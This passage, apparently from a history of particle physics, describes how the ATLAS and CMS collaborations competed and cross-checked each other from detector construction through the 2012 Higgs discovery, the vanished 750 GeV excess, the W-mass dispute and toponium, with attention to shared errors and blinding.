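Hoecker reports that ATLAS needed another 72 million francs to finish, an overrun of 15%. These figures are in 1995 prices and cover only the "core" cost, which includes materials and work by industry but not the salaries of the physicists, engineers and technicians at the institutes. Hoecker estimates that American accounting, which includes all salaries, would multiply the cost by two or three, raising ATLAS's 547 million francs to about 1.1 to 1.6 billion. Running the detector costs about 21 million francs a year, which the funding agencies divide according to how many authors each supports.

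The 2009 CERN guide cited earlier puts the material cost at 540 million francs for ATLAS and 500 million for CMS. Having two detectors that could each test most of the other's results therefore meant paying nearly as much for the second as for the first, whereas UA2 had cost about a third as much as UA1.

Even the core figures are not strictly comparable. Hoecker explains that American agencies require a reserve for unexpected costs, much of Europe does not, and Japan tends not to state full costs. Because agencies promised components rather than money, the same item could also cost different amounts in different countries. The 40 million franc difference between the two totals is too small to show that either team was more efficient.

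### Whether rivalry changed the detectors

Competition had its clearest effect before CERN chose the detectors, when the ASCOT and EAGLE teams had a strong reason to combine their designs because only two places were available. There is much less evidence that ATLAS and CMS changed each other's plans after that. CMS chose lead tungstate in September 1994 after beam tests, partly for its cost, according to CERN Courier's *CMS*. In 1999 the team replaced the gas chambers planned for its outer tracker with silicon, which had become cheaper. Both decisions had technical and financial reasons that would have applied without a rival.

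Some of the strongest competition took place inside the collaborations. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina observed UA2 and the early years of ATLAS for *Epistemic Cultures* (1999). She described how ATLAS physicists put off choosing between technologies while competing groups continued to develop and test them. This gave the weaker options a fair chance and made the final choice easier to accept. According to CERN Courier, some groups had to abandon many years of excellent work and switch to the winning technology.

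Knorr Cetina found that cooperation within a physics collaboration largely replaced the competition between individuals that she saw in molecular biology. Members depended on one detector and published under a shared author list. Between collaborations, she saw both rivalry and mutual checking, since physicists used another experiment's results to judge their own. However, she studied ATLAS more closely than CMS and finished her book long before either had collisions to analyse.

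The ATLAS and CMS teams worried more about other colliders than about each other. In CERN's essay, an ATLAS physicist calls other colliders "our most dangerous competitors" and describes the rivalry between LHC experiments as local. The main threat was the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) in Texas, until Congress cancelled it in 1993. Its planned collision energy was 40 TeV (40,000 GeV), against about 16 TeV for the LHC. A 1987 study concluded that the LHC would need a much higher collision rate to compete. As a result, both detectors had to cope with overlapping collisions and intense radiation.

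When Congress cancelled the SSC, many American physicists joined ATLAS and CMS. According to CERN Courier, this notably affected what the finished detectors could do. At the time, the spokespersons were travelling the world to recruit institutes, sometimes competing with CERN, which wanted the same countries to contribute to the accelerator.

Competition from Fermilab's upgraded Tevatron later changed how the teams planned to claim a discovery. Until the late 1990s, ATLAS and CMS estimated how much data they would need to reach 5 sigma in a single type of Higgs decay. The Tevatron teams expected so few Higgs bosons that they had to combine searches for every type of decay, and the LHC teams then adopted the same approach. It made better use of the data, but physicists had to understand the errors common to the searches.

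Rivalry could do little to speed up construction, because neither team could take data until CERN finished the LHC. The accelerator and both detectors were originally due to be ready in summer 2005. In 2001 CERN announced large cost overruns, mainly on the accelerator, and delayed the LHC by two years. Both teams needed the extra time, since many of their components were already late. CMS received its cavern more than a year after ATLAS, but its team could keep working because it had planned to assemble the detector in large sections above ground.

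Both detectors were essentially complete when the first beams circulated on 10 September 2008. Rivalry may have made each team more determined to be ready, because missing the first collisions would have given the other a head start, though the accelerator's schedule would have put pressure on a single team too. On 19 September an electrical fault damaged the accelerator, and both teams had to wait until late 2009 for their first collisions.

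## 2010–2012: The Higgs search by two separated teams

ATLAS and CMS announced the discovery of the Higgs boson only two and a half years after their first collisions. In CERN's essay *The long hunt for the Higgs boson*, an ATLAS physicist who had worked on the project for about twenty years calls this speed a huge surprise. The accelerator's experts had given the teams cautious forecasts, but in 2011 the collision rate rose so quickly that physicists on night shifts sometimes had to change the trigger settings on the fly to avoid recording more data than they could store. By the end of that year, each team had about 5 inverse femtobarns of data.

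Theory does not predict the mass of the Higgs, but for any given mass it predicts how often collisions should produce a Higgs and how often the Higgs should decay in each possible way. A team that saw extra events at some mass could therefore check whether their number roughly matched the prediction. If a team saw too few events to be consistent with a Higgs of a given mass, it could exclude that mass, by convention at 95% confidence.

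### Separate analyses and shared predictions

Several hundred people in each team worked on the Higgs. ATLAS explained in a November 2011 blog post that each team used its own software, so a particle that ATLAS accepted as an electron might not pass as one in CMS.

Both teams compared their data with largely the same predictions. Members of ATLAS and CMS had joined theorists in a working group that calculated the Higgs boson's production rates and decay probabilities. The teams had also developed their statistical method together, according to CMS's discovery paper, *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (2012). A predicted production rate that was too low would have made both teams think they were seeing too many Higgs bosons, but it could not have created a bump in the data where there was no particle.

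Within each team, editorial boards and other reviewers had to approve a result before anyone could publish it. The ATLAS physicist recalls that in summer and autumn 2011 some small groups "jumped the gun" by adjusting their selections, perhaps unwittingly, in ways that enlarged an upward fluctuation. He blames human nature and the tension at every level, including management. Blinding, checks of each background and often gruelling reviews contained these episodes fairly easily, and he contrasts this with the days of UA1 and UA2.

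He also describes a weakness in the reviews. Hundreds of people attended the most important approval meetings, many by video, but nobody could attend every one. A physicist who raised a serious objection later, when the draft paper circulated, met resistance because a delay could mean missing a conference. A rival team has no such reason to let the result pass, so it can partly make up for this weakness.

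### The first combination

The two teams first tried pooling their data and searching as one in 2011, and ATLAS says the work took almost ten months. Physicists from both teams had to agree on the theoretical predictions, the method for setting limits and which uncertainties the two experiments shared. Each team then put its data and statistical model into a shared format and passed them to the other. Both teams built the full combination separately, and their results agreed very well.

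The teams presented their combined result in Paris in November 2011. It excluded a Higgs with a mass between 141 and 476 GeV. But by then each team had collected more than twice as much data as it had contributed to the combination, so either one could match the joint sample. With all its 2011 data, CMS alone excluded every mass from 127 to 600 GeV. The combination had taken so long that it no longer improved the search, but it gave the teams a procedure they could reuse.

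### The hints of December 2011

On 13 December 2011, the teams presented their latest results separately at CERN. Fabiola Gianotti and Joe Incandela, the spokespersons of ATLAS and CMS at the time of the discovery, recall in an article for CERN that the data had narrowed the possible mass of the Higgs to between about 115 and 130 GeV. Both teams saw an excess near 125 GeV, with local significances between 2.6 and 3.6 sigma.

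ATLAS's discovery paper, *Observation of a New Particle* (2012), gives the published significance of the excess in the 2011 data as 2.9 sigma for ATLAS and 3.1 for CMS. The significances of two independent excesses at the same mass combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares, so pooling the December results would have given about 4.2 sigma. That is below the 5 sigma needed to claim a discovery, even before adjusting for the range of masses searched. CERN also had reason to be careful, since LEP's Higgs hint had faded after closer analysis.

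In spring 2012 CERN raised the collision energy from 7 to 8 TeV, which increased the predicted production of a 125 GeV Higgs by 27%. The beams were also more intense, so about 20 collisions overlapped each time two bunches crossed, up from about 10 the year before. Both teams therefore had to revise how they selected events.

### Blinding in 2012

Everyone now knew where to look, so blinding was more important than before. CMS required its groups to fix their methods and get formal approval before examining data in the signal region, a more formal version of its 2011 rules. ATLAS tuned its two-photon and four-lepton searches on simulated events and froze them before looking at the 8 TeV data. In its search for decays into two W bosons, it hid the data relevant to Higgs masses of 110 to 140 GeV until its predictions matched the data in samples dominated by background.

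CMS chose the main version of its two-photon analysis in advance, so it could not pick the most impressive of its three results afterwards. The main version, which used machine learning to sort the events, gave 4.1 sigma. On the same data, a simpler version gave 3.7, and one with a different model of the background gave 4.6. These two served as checks on the software and the background model.

Both teams had already studied the 2011 data, so neither could be fully blind to them. When they reanalysed those data with improved methods, the significance rose from 2.9 to 3.6 sigma in ATLAS and from 3.1 to 3.2 sigma in CMS. ATLAS had tuned its new methods on simulation, so its increase need not reflect bias. The 2012 data were still the cleaner test, because the 2011 hints had fixed the mass in advance and nobody had seen the new events.

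### Three people with the full picture

By the middle of June, ATLAS had a new excess in two photons at the same mass as before, but nothing in the rarer four-lepton decays. Gianotti and Incandela had agreed they needed a signal in both types of decay before they went to CERN's Director-General, Rolf Heuer. Then CMS unblinded its data and found excesses of about 4 sigma in photons and 3 sigma in leptons. ATLAS's first four-lepton candidates arrived at about the same time, and the two spokespersons went to see Heuer.

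For the next few weeks Gianotti and Incandela told each other their teams' results almost daily, but did not pass the other team's results on to their own collaborations. They write that only they and Heuer knew what both teams had found. They wanted to stop the teams from influencing each other and to keep emotions out of the work.

This was an exception to the separation, but it came late. Both teams had already fixed their selections, so neither spokesperson could use the other's result to change which events counted. The spokespersons could still influence how many more checks their teams made, how the teams dealt with late problems and when they were ready to announce. A spokesperson who knows that the rival team has the same bump at the same mass has less reason to keep looking for a mistake. So although the two measurements were independent, the decisions to announce them were not.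 By waiting until both teams had a signal, the spokespersons also ensured that neither team would make a claim alone, as UA1 had done with its first W paper.

According to Symmetry's *Higgs-like particle*, members of ATLAS and CMS met too often for the results to stay strictly confidential in the last days. Blogs were already reporting that both teams had extra events with two photons or two Z bosons. When Gianotti showed the result to all of ATLAS in late June, she joked that members should not show happy faces to CMS. Incandela sent his team a deliberately vague email about an upcoming seminar.

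The teams had already lost some independence in December 2011, when each learned from public talks that the other had an excess near 125 GeV. Keeping the new numbers secret could not remove the expectation of a signal there, so the main protection against its influence was to fix the analyses in advance.

### The announcement of 4 July

Both teams had planned to present their results at a conference in Melbourne in early July. The CERN Council met in the week of 18 June and decided to hold the announcement at CERN instead. CERN chose 4 July, the latest date that would let both spokespersons reach Melbourne for the main sessions. The teams kept checking their results until a few days before the seminar.

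People camped outside the auditorium overnight, and half a million watched the seminar online. Each team showed a signal of about 5 sigma. Heuer then said, "I think we have it." He had waited to hear from both teams, whereas Schopper had announced the W in 1983 when only UA1 had submitted a paper. The two discovery papers appeared in the same volume of Physics Letters B, so neither team could claim to be first.

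The table gives the results from those papers. Figures in brackets are the significances each team expected if the standard model Higgs existed.

| | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 data, at 7 TeV (inverse femtobarns) | 4.8 | Up to 5.1 |
| 2012 data, at 8 TeV (inverse femtobarns) | 5.8 | Up to 5.3 |
| Two photons | 4.5 sigma (2.5) | 4.1 sigma (2.8) |
| Two Zs, decaying to four leptons | 3.6 sigma (2.7) | 3.2 sigma (3.8) |
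| Two Ws | 2.8 sigma (2.3) | 1.6 sigma (2.4) |
| Taus and bottom quarks | 2011 data only | 0.5 sigma (2.4) |
| 2011 data alone | 3.6 sigma | 3.2 sigma |
| 2012 data alone | 4.9 sigma | 3.8 sigma |
| All data, local significance | 5.9 sigma (4.9) | 5.0 sigma (5.8) |
| All data, global significance | 5.1 sigma for 110–600 GeV; 5.3 for 110–150 GeV | 4.5 sigma for 110–145 GeV; 4.6 for 115–130 GeV |
| Mass (GeV; statistical, then systematic error) | 126.0 ± 0.4 ± 0.4 | 125.3 ± 0.4 ± 0.5 |
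| Signal relative to the prediction | 1.4 ± 0.3 | 0.87 ± 0.23 |

The significance of ATLAS's signal rose from about 5 sigma at the July seminar to 5.9 in the paper, largely because the team added its 2012 search for Higgs decays to two W bosons, which had not been ready in July.

The two strongest searches were very different. In the two-photon search, CMS expected about 180 Higgs decays on top of roughly 750 background events per GeV of mass. To find such a small bump, the team sorted events into classes by how accurately it could measure them and how much background it expected, then gave the best ones more weight. In the best class of the 2012 data, it expected only about 6 Higgs decays, but also only about 7 background events per GeV.

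The four-lepton search had few events and little background. CMS found nine events between 121.5 and 130.5 GeV, where it expected 3.8 from background. The excess would be only about 2 sigma from counting alone. CMS reached 3.2 sigma by also using each event's mass and how closely its lepton angles and lepton-pair masses matched a Higgs decay.

CMS also had a puzzling result in decays into taus, where it expected a 1.4 sigma excess and found none. ATLAS had not yet searched for these decays in its 2012 data, so it could not help determine whether the deficit was chance or a sign that the new particle was not the standard model Higgs. Both papers described the particle as compatible with the standard model Higgs, but neither called it a Higgs boson in its title.

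### What each result added to the other

ATLAS could rule out chance without CMS, because it put the probability that background alone would produce its excess at about 1 in 600 million. CMS had more need of its rival's result to rule out chance, because its global significance, which allows for an excess appearing at any mass in the search range, was below 5 sigma. Since ATLAS had found an excess at the same mass, most of that allowance was no longer needed.

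The more important gain was protection against mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that one discovery claim in 20 rests on an unnoticed mistake. If two teams make unrelated mistakes, both will be wrong once in 400 times. To match, their false signals would also have to appear at about the same mass. By 2012, earlier searches had left only masses between roughly 116 and 127 GeV, and two false signals placed at random in that range would be within 1 GeV of each other about 17% of the time. Agreement on the mass was therefore weaker evidence than it might seem, but requiring it would still reduce the chance of two matching mistakes to about 1 in 2,300.

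This calculation fails if the mistakes have a common cause. That was unlikely in the two-photon search, because each team estimated the background by fitting a smooth curve to its own data and the two calorimeters worked differently. In the four-lepton search, both teams relied on theory and simulation for the main background, pairs of Zs that do not come from a Higgs. If the theory had underestimated the rate, both teams would have seen more events than expected, but over a wide range of masses. CMS found 21 events between 110 and 160 GeV, where it expected 20 from background. Outside the narrow region around 125 GeV it found slightly fewer events than expected, so a general underestimate could not explain the peak.

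Physicists also had some evidence from another laboratory, where CDF and DØ at the Tevatron reported a broad excess between 120 and 135 GeV. At 125 GeV its local significance was 2.7 sigma in CDF, 1.1 in DØ and 2.8 for the two combined. The excess was too weak to establish a particle and too broad to give an accurate mass. But it came from a different accelerator, so a fault in the LHC's beams could not have affected it.

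### The joint results of 2015 and 2016

After the discovery, both teams kept collecting data until the end of 2012, when each had about 25 inverse femtobarns. Each team published its own measurements before the two combined them.

*Combined Measurement of the Higgs Boson Mass in pp Collisions* (2015) gives a mass of 125.09 ± 0.21 (statistical) ± 0.11 (systematic) GeV. The teams fitted four mass peaks together, one from decays to two photons and one from decays to four leptons in each detector. The fit included about 300 extra parameters for the shape of the background and other uncertainties. Most of the error was statistical, so having two detectors improved the result, unlike at LEP, where uncertainty in the beam energy limited the measurement of the Z boson's mass.

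CMS contributed 63% of the weight in the combined Higgs mass measurement, mainly because it measured photon pairs more accurately. Using photon pairs alone, CMS measured the mass with a total error of 0.34 GeV, compared with 0.51 GeV for ATLAS.

The physicists also had to decide which errors the teams shared. They treated theoretical uncertainty as fully shared and the energy calibrations as independent, apart from the mass of the Z, which both teams used as a reference. LEP had measured the Z mass so precisely that its uncertainty could shift the measured Higgs mass by only about 0.003 GeV. Treating the rest of the calibration as independent is reasonable but not completely safe, because both teams rely on the Geant simulation software.

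The two teams' results did not fully agree. ATLAS's Higgs mass from photons was 1.3 ± 0.6 GeV above CMS's, a difference of 2.1 sigma, while its mass from leptons was 0.9 ± 0.7 GeV below. When each team averaged its two masses, the differences mostly cancelled, leaving only 0.4 ± 0.5 GeV. The averages alone would have made the measurements seem to agree better than they did. With the separate measurements, it was possible to test whether the four results were spread too widely. The chance of a spread at least this wide was 10%, which is not alarming.

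The second joint paper, *Measurements of the Higgs boson production and decay rates* (2016), covers five ways of producing a Higgs and six ways it can decay. Overall, the teams found 1.09 ± 0.11 times as many Higgs events as the standard model predicts. One team's 2012 value had been high (1.4) and the other's low (0.87), with a weighted average of about 1.07.

The joint analysis gave 5.5 sigma for Higgs decays into taus, which settled the puzzle of CMS's missing signal. It also gave 5.4 sigma for vector boson fusion, in which two quarks each emit a W or a Z and these merge into a Higgs. For these rarer processes, pooling the data was more useful than comparing two separate results with large errors.

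More detectors would not have reduced every uncertainty. Theorists' prediction for the total production rate was uncertain by about 9%, and both teams divided their measured rates by the same prediction. For the main production process, both also simulated the collision with the same program, Powheg, and used different versions of a second program, Pythia, to simulate the particles that emerge afterwards. Using the same theory made the results easy to combine, but the teams could not test that theory by comparing their results.

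### Whether the race saved time

The amount of data largely determined when the teams could make the discovery. With the data in their papers, ATLAS could expect 4.9 sigma from a standard model Higgs, and CMS could expect 5.8. With average luck, a single team with either detector would have reached 5 sigma at about the time of the announcement or a few weeks earlier.

Analysing the data as one team might have been slightly faster. With the improved methods of 2012, the 2011 data gave 3.6 sigma in ATLAS and 3.2 in CMS, or about 4.8 combined. On that basis, adding about a twentieth of the new data would have taken a joint analysis past 5 sigma, perhaps two months before July. But the teams only finished improving their methods that spring, and their first combination of results had taken almost ten months. A joint claim would also have left no second team at the LHC to check it.

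Rivalry could still have shortened the time between recording the data and presenting it. The teams took data into June and showed their results on 4 July, which is very quick for such a complicated analysis. Gianotti and Incandela describe people working around the clock. But the conference date was a deadline that a single team would also have faced. Competition from Fermilab had mostly ended, because the Tevatron had closed in September 2011. If the race saved any time, it was probably only weeks in a project that had taken more than twenty years.

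The second team may have saved more time by making the result believable. CERN could have announced a 5 sigma excess from one detector on the same day, but Heuer might have preferred to wait for more data before calling it a discovery. Gianotti and Incandela recall that the results were so compelling, neither needed the extra slides they had prepared to defend the details.

The race also strained the physicists. The ATLAS physicist remembers "almost unbearable stress" during the search, when the two teams worked somewhat secretly and every day could bring a breakthrough or a false alarm. He is more critical of the years after the discovery, when competition between the teams remained very high, "too high in my opinion", even though the particle had been found and what remained was to measure it. Many members who wanted to follow the important Higgs analyses could not keep up because the groups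 were hurrying to meet conference deadlines and match the other team's pace.

That harms reliability as well as comfort, since people who can't follow an analysis can't find its mistakes. He had reviewed some of ATLAS's key Higgs analyses, so he knew how little time there was, but he gives no example of an error that went undetected. He also calls the race healthy, and thinks the discovery is the best argument in the history of particle physics for giving every large new accelerator two general-purpose experiments of equal potential.

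## 2013–2026: Agreement, disagreement and shared error since the Higgs

CERN shut the LHC down in early 2013 and restarted it in 2015 at a collision energy of 13 TeV, up from 8. In December 2015 ATLAS and CMS each reported more photon pairs than expected at a combined mass near 750 GeV, six times the mass of the Higgs. The standard model has no particle that could produce such an excess, so a real signal would have been a bigger surprise than the Higgs.

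The table gives the results from ATLAS's *Search for resonances in diphoton events* (2016) and CMS's *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions* (2016). A particle's width is the natural spread in its mass, and particles that decay faster have larger widths. The ATLAS figures are for a particle without spin, and CMS found similar values whether or not it assumed the particle had spin.

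| | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Data at 13 TeV (inverse femtobarns) | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Data at 8 TeV included in the result | None | 19.7 |
| Masses searched (GeV) | 200–2,000 | 500–4,000 |
| Highest local significance | 3.9 sigma | 3.4 sigma |
| Global significance | 2.1 sigma | 1.6 sigma |
| Width that fitted best | About 45 GeV | About 0.1 GeV |
| Local significance for a narrow particle | 2.9 sigma | 3.4 sigma |
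| Local significance for a wide particle | 3.9 sigma | 2.3 sigma |

Neither team claimed a discovery, and CMS wrote that it needed more data to determine the origin of the excess. Both had looked for faults. ATLAS compared the events in the excess with those at higher and lower masses and found no unusual difference in their jets or missing energy. CMS had chosen its selection criteria before looking at the masses in the search region, and the showers in its detector looked like those of genuine photons. These checks can reveal a faulty calorimeter or a biased selection, but they cannot rule out a chance cluster of genuine photon pairs.

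More data settled the question. By August 2016, when a conference was held in Chicago, ATLAS had recorded another 12.2 inverse femtobarns, nearly four times its 2015 sample. Lenzi (2016), in *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector*, reported no significant excess near 750 GeV in the new data. With improved software, the 2015 data alone still showed a 3.4 sigma excess at 730 GeV. If that excess had been real and as large as it looked, it should have appeared in the new data at about 6.6 sigma. In the combined data from both years, the largest excess between 700 and 800 GeV was only 2.3 sigma locally and less than 1 sigma globally. The excess also disappeared in CMS's larger sample.

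### Why agreement misled theorists

By then theorists had written about 500 papers on the new particle, according to Fowlie's *Comment on "Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results"* (2021). One of them, *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015), said the teams had announced "the observation of a new resonance", but also listed their low global significances. Another, *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015), pooled the two excesses, put the global significance above 3 sigma and called this strong evidence for new physics.

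The pooled figure was reasonable within limits, because a team testing its rival's bump needs little or no trial factor. For a narrow particle, the published local significances of 2.9 and 3.4 sigma combine to about 4.5 sigma. For a wide one, 3.9 and 2.3 also combine to about 4.5. Using each team's preferred width would give 5.2 sigma, but a particle has only one width. ATLAS's figures imply a trial factor of about 370, which reduces the pooled excess to roughly 3 sigma.

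However, this allows only for the range of masses and widths in one kind of search. ATLAS and CMS look for new particles in many ways, and a shared bump in any of them would have excited theorists just as much. If the two teams' data covered 300 independent searches, for example, the chance of at least one pooled excess of 3 sigma or more would be about one in three.

Fowlie also argues that physicists read too much into p-values. A p-value is the probability that background alone would produce an excess at least as large as the one observed. He cites a theorem showing that, under mild assumptions, a p-value of 5% leaves at least about a 30% chance of no effect, even if the odds were equal beforehand. According to the theorem, a result with p-value p multiplies the odds of no effect by at least −e·p·ln(p), which is about 0.024 for a 3 sigma excess. A theorist who had given a new particle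 of this kind a 1% chance before seeing the data should therefore still have thought a fluctuation at least 70% likely.

The signal was also small. *Phenomenology of a 750 GeV Singlet* (2015) lists ATLAS's counts in six bins around 750 GeV as 10, 10, 14, 9, 5 and 2, so only a handful of events distinguished the bump from a smooth curve. In January 2016, Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues argued in *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation* that ATLAS had fitted its background with too simple a curve, which followed the plentiful events at low mass and fell too low near 750 GeV. With a more flexible curve, they got a significance of 2 sigma instead of 3.9.

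ATLAS had some evidence against this. A statistical test in its published paper showed no need for a more flexible curve. For masses between 720 and 780 GeV, the fitted curve predicted 6.8 background events and a separate method based on theory and simulation predicted 6.7. So a chance fluctuation is a better explanation than a bad fit, though the dispute shows how much the significance depended on the choice of curve.

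As with the odd Z decays of 1983, a second detector had made a false signal more convincing. The teams were careful, so the main harm was the time theorists wasted on it. Fowlie thinks particle physicists should count such episodes as errors even when nobody claims 5 sigma, and says that similar anomalies attract attention and then vanish every year.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose each team has a 0.00135 chance of a false alarm, which is the chance of a 3 sigma fluctuation. If the false alarms are independent, the chance that both teams have one is 0.00135², or 1.8 in a million.

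If one false alarm in ten comes from an error that the other team shares, each team has a 0.000135 chance of a false alarm that affects both and a 0.001215 chance of one of its own. The probability of a false agreement is then 0.000135 + 0.001215², or about 1.4 in 10,000, which is 75 times higher than if the teams' errors were independent.

| Share of false alarms that come from a shared error | False agreements per million | Compared with independent teams |
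|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 1 |
| 1% | 15 | 8 times |
| 10% | 136 | 75 times |
| All | 1,350 | 741 times |

These shares are invented, and nobody has measured the real share. The first row applies to chance fluctuations, because separate data do not share them. The other rows apply only to mistakes. The 750 GeV excess seems to have been two separate fluctuations, which were unlikely in any one search but much less unlikely across all the searches the teams made.

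If the share is 10%, adding a second team makes false alarms about ten times rarer, instead of 741 times. A third team with the same shared error would barely improve on that, because that error causes almost all the remaining false agreements. A stricter threshold wouldn't help either, since it reduces only false alarms caused by chance. The same arithmetic applies to computer programs, including AI systems, built from common parts.

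### Shared inputs

Philosophers of science call a result robust if several methods with different assumptions all lead to it. Kent Staley, who has written on evidence in particle physics, distinguishes the strength of evidence from its security, meaning how well a claim would survive if one of its assumptions proved false. A second detector adds to security only where it doesn't rely on an assumption that the first one needed. The ATLAS and CMS calorimeters meet this condition because they work differently, but the two experiments also share many inputs.

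| Shared input | What an error could do | How physicists can look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Event generators, the programs that simulate collisions | Give both teams the wrong background | Use a second program, or real events that contain no signal |
| Parton distribution functions | Distort production rates and the momenta of Ws | Compare different sets, or use a collider with different beams |
| Detector simulation | Shift both teams' energies or efficiencies | Use test beams and known particles such as the Z |
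| Theory predictions | Make a correct measurement look like an excess or deficit | Ask other theorists to repeat the calculation by another method |
| Accelerator conditions | Shift the collision energy in both detectors | Measure the beams directly |
| Knowledge of the rival's result | Encourage a team to find the same thing | Fix the analysis before looking at the data |

The 750 GeV searches shared several of these inputs. Both teams simulated the main background, ordinary pairs of photons, with version 2.1 of the Sherpa program. Both also used the Pythia program, simulated the detector with Geant, and used the same set of parton distribution functions for some of their simulated signals. In the search for a particle without spin, each team fitted a background curve to its own data, as in the Higgs search. This protected the results from most errors in the simulation. But both teams had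 used simulated events to decide whether the curve was suitable, so a flaw in Sherpa could have led both to accept a bad one. ATLAS reduced this risk by also testing its curve on events from a different calculation.

Checking one theory against another has limits too. Junk and Lyons note that physicists often estimate a prediction's uncertainty by comparing the work of different groups of theorists, but all the groups may have made the same error, so the true value could lie outside the range of their predictions.

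Their most worrying example concerns knowledge of other teams' results. In 2003 four experiments reported a five-quark particle, the Θ⁺, with a mass of about 1.54 GeV and significances of 4 to 5 sigma. Six more experiments reported evidence for it over the next couple of years, and some of the physicists received national prizes. Other experiments, many of them with far more events, found nothing. One of these repeated an earlier positive experiment with the same reaction and beam energy but much more data, and did not see the particle. Physicists concluded that the Θ⁺ does not exist.

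Junk and Lyons suggest that the experimenters had estimated their backgrounds badly, had some bad luck, and had chosen their events and the particle's mass while looking at the data. Using different detectors gave little protection once everyone knew roughly what mass the particle should have. Ten weak confirmations were poorer evidence than one experiment with a large sample.

Measurements of known particles show a milder version of the problem. Other physicists plotted successive measurements of the same quantities against time and found that new values tended to resemble earlier ones more than they should. Experimenters may have stopped looking for mistakes once their results agreed with the accepted value, but shared systematic errors would also produce this pattern. Junk and Lyons think both may have contributed.

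Each collaboration usually has its own committee of statistics experts, because a joint committee would see both teams' unpublished results. Members also fear that a rival would advise them to quote larger errors, which would make their results look weaker. Once a team submits a paper, however, the journal often sends it to referees from the rival collaboration, who may notice a problem that its thousands of authors missed.

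### The mass of the W

In 2022 the CDF team published a new measurement of the W's mass, based on data recorded before the Tevatron closed in 2011. *Electroweak precision tests* (2025) gives its accuracy as 9 MeV, about twice that of the average of all previous measurements. The new result disagreed with those measurements, including the one by CDF's rival DØ. *Status of the W boson mass* (2025) puts the result 7.2 sigma from the standard model's prediction. Since the error is at least 9 MeV, the gap is at least 65 MeV.

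A difference of 65 MeV is less than 0.1% of the W's mass, whereas UA1's energy scale was uncertain by about 3 GeV. Physicists still rely on the Jacobian peak, which lies at half the W's mass, so a 65 MeV change in the mass moves the peak by only about 33 MeV. To measure the mass to within 9 MeV, a team has to know the momentum of its muons to about one part in 9,000.

CMS then made its first measurement of the W mass, using 16.8 inverse femtobarns of data from 2016. *Modeling Uncertainties on the Z Boson Background* (2025) describes how its method differed from those of ATLAS and CDF. ATLAS and CDF had used both electrons and muons, and both the transverse momentum and the transverse mass, whereas CMS used only muons and only their transverse momentum. It calibrated this momentum mainly with decays of the J/ψ, a particle whose mass physicists know very accurately, and used the Z to estimate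 how far the calibration might still be wrong. It also fitted the W's mass together with the uncertain inputs, so that the data could correct them.

CMS's result was about as precise as CDF's, but it agreed with the average of the other experiments and was very close to ATLAS's value. Before CMS published, physicists had to weigh one very precise measurement against several less precise ones. CMS's result made it much easier to believe that CDF was wrong. Because CMS used a different method, its agreement with ATLAS was also stronger evidence than a repeat of ATLAS's analysis would have been.

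Nevertheless, ATLAS and CMS are not fully independent here. Both need parton distribution functions to predict how Ws move, which affects the muons' momenta. The problem is worse at the LHC, which collides protons with protons, than it was at the Tevatron, where antiprotons supplied plenty of antiquarks to make Ws. An error in these functions could therefore shift both LHC results more than CDF's.

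*Status of the W boson mass* compares the experiments after converting the results of DØ, CDF and LHCb to one set of parton distribution functions and one model of how Ws are produced. If a result still disagrees, the cause must be something other than differences in these two inputs. But any error in the chosen set then affects every result, so agreement between the converted results is little evidence that the set is right.

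Physicists also have to decide how to treat CDF's outlying result. They can keep it in the average and enlarge the error to reflect the disagreement, which allows for the possibility that any of the experiments is wrong. *Electroweak precision tests* mentions this option but leaves CDF out of its main average. Leaving it out means trusting the majority, which is justified only if the majority's errors are largely independent.

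Many theorists had already proposed new particles to explain CDF's value. *Status of the W boson mass* objects that new physics could hardly explain why CDF disagreed with all the other experiments, since they were measuring the same particle. It also points out that CDF's earlier measurement, from a fifth of the data, comes to 80,400 MeV after corrections, with an error of about 19 MeV. That value conflicts much less with the theory. The rival results suggest that CDF made a mistake but don't show what it was, and CDF has no collider with which to repeat the measurement.

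### Top quarks at threshold

In March 2025 CMS reported more pairs of top quarks and antiquarks than predicted near the threshold of about 345 GeV, which is twice the top quark's mass and the lowest energy at which a collision can produce a pair. A top quark lasts only about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ seconds, normally too short a time to bind to anything. But near the threshold the quark and antiquark move slowly relative to each other, and the strong force can briefly draw them together before one decays. Theorists suggested such a state, called toponium, almost 40 years ago (ATLAS conference paper, *Observation of a cross-section enhancement near the tt̄ production threshold*, 2026).

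Because toponium would not produce a sharp bump, CMS looked for extra events near the threshold and for a pattern in the angles of the decay products, which shows how the two quarks' spins are aligned. *Observation of a pseudoscalar excess at the top quark pair production threshold* (2025) reports a cross-section of 8.8 picobarns, with an error of +1.2 or −1.4, based on events with two electrons or muons in 138 inverse femtobarns of data. This implies about 1.2 million such pairs in the data before any selection, so chance was not the main worry.

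ATLAS reported the same effect within a few months. It measured a cross-section of 9.3 picobarns, with an error of +1.4/−1.3, according to *Top-Antitop Production and Decay at Threshold at the LHC* (2026). *On Recent measurements of Toponium Threshold Enhancement* (2025) gives ATLAS's significance as 7.7 sigma. The two cross-sections differ by 0.5 picobarns, much less than the errors.

Two teams with different detectors are very unlikely to have found the same excess by chance or through unrelated faults. But both had to subtract a predicted background of ordinary top pairs, and *Experimental Review of the Quarkonium Physics at the LHC* (2025) says that they followed a similar strategy and that the region near the threshold remains hard to simulate. Both teams had previously seen their data differ from the simulations there, which the review attributes to toponium. If so, the standard simulations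 had left out a real effect, and both teams' predictions were missing it.

The teams did model the signal differently. CMS used a simplified model of toponium. *ATLAS and CMS measurements of the tt̄ cross section* (2026) explains that ATLAS started from a calculation of two gluons turning into two Ws and two bottom quarks, the particles a top pair decays into. ATLAS then weighted each event according to how much the attraction between the top quarks should raise its probability.

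*Top-Antitop Production and Decay at Threshold at the LHC* accepts that there is an excess over the teams' simulations but disputes how the teams describe it. The theory of the strong force already predicts toponium, so the paper calls it contradictory to report an excess above that theory's prediction and then say the theory explains it. Effects unrelated to a bound state also increase the number of top pairs near the threshold. A third detector that used the same prediction could not settle this argument, because the disagreement is about what the prediction should include.

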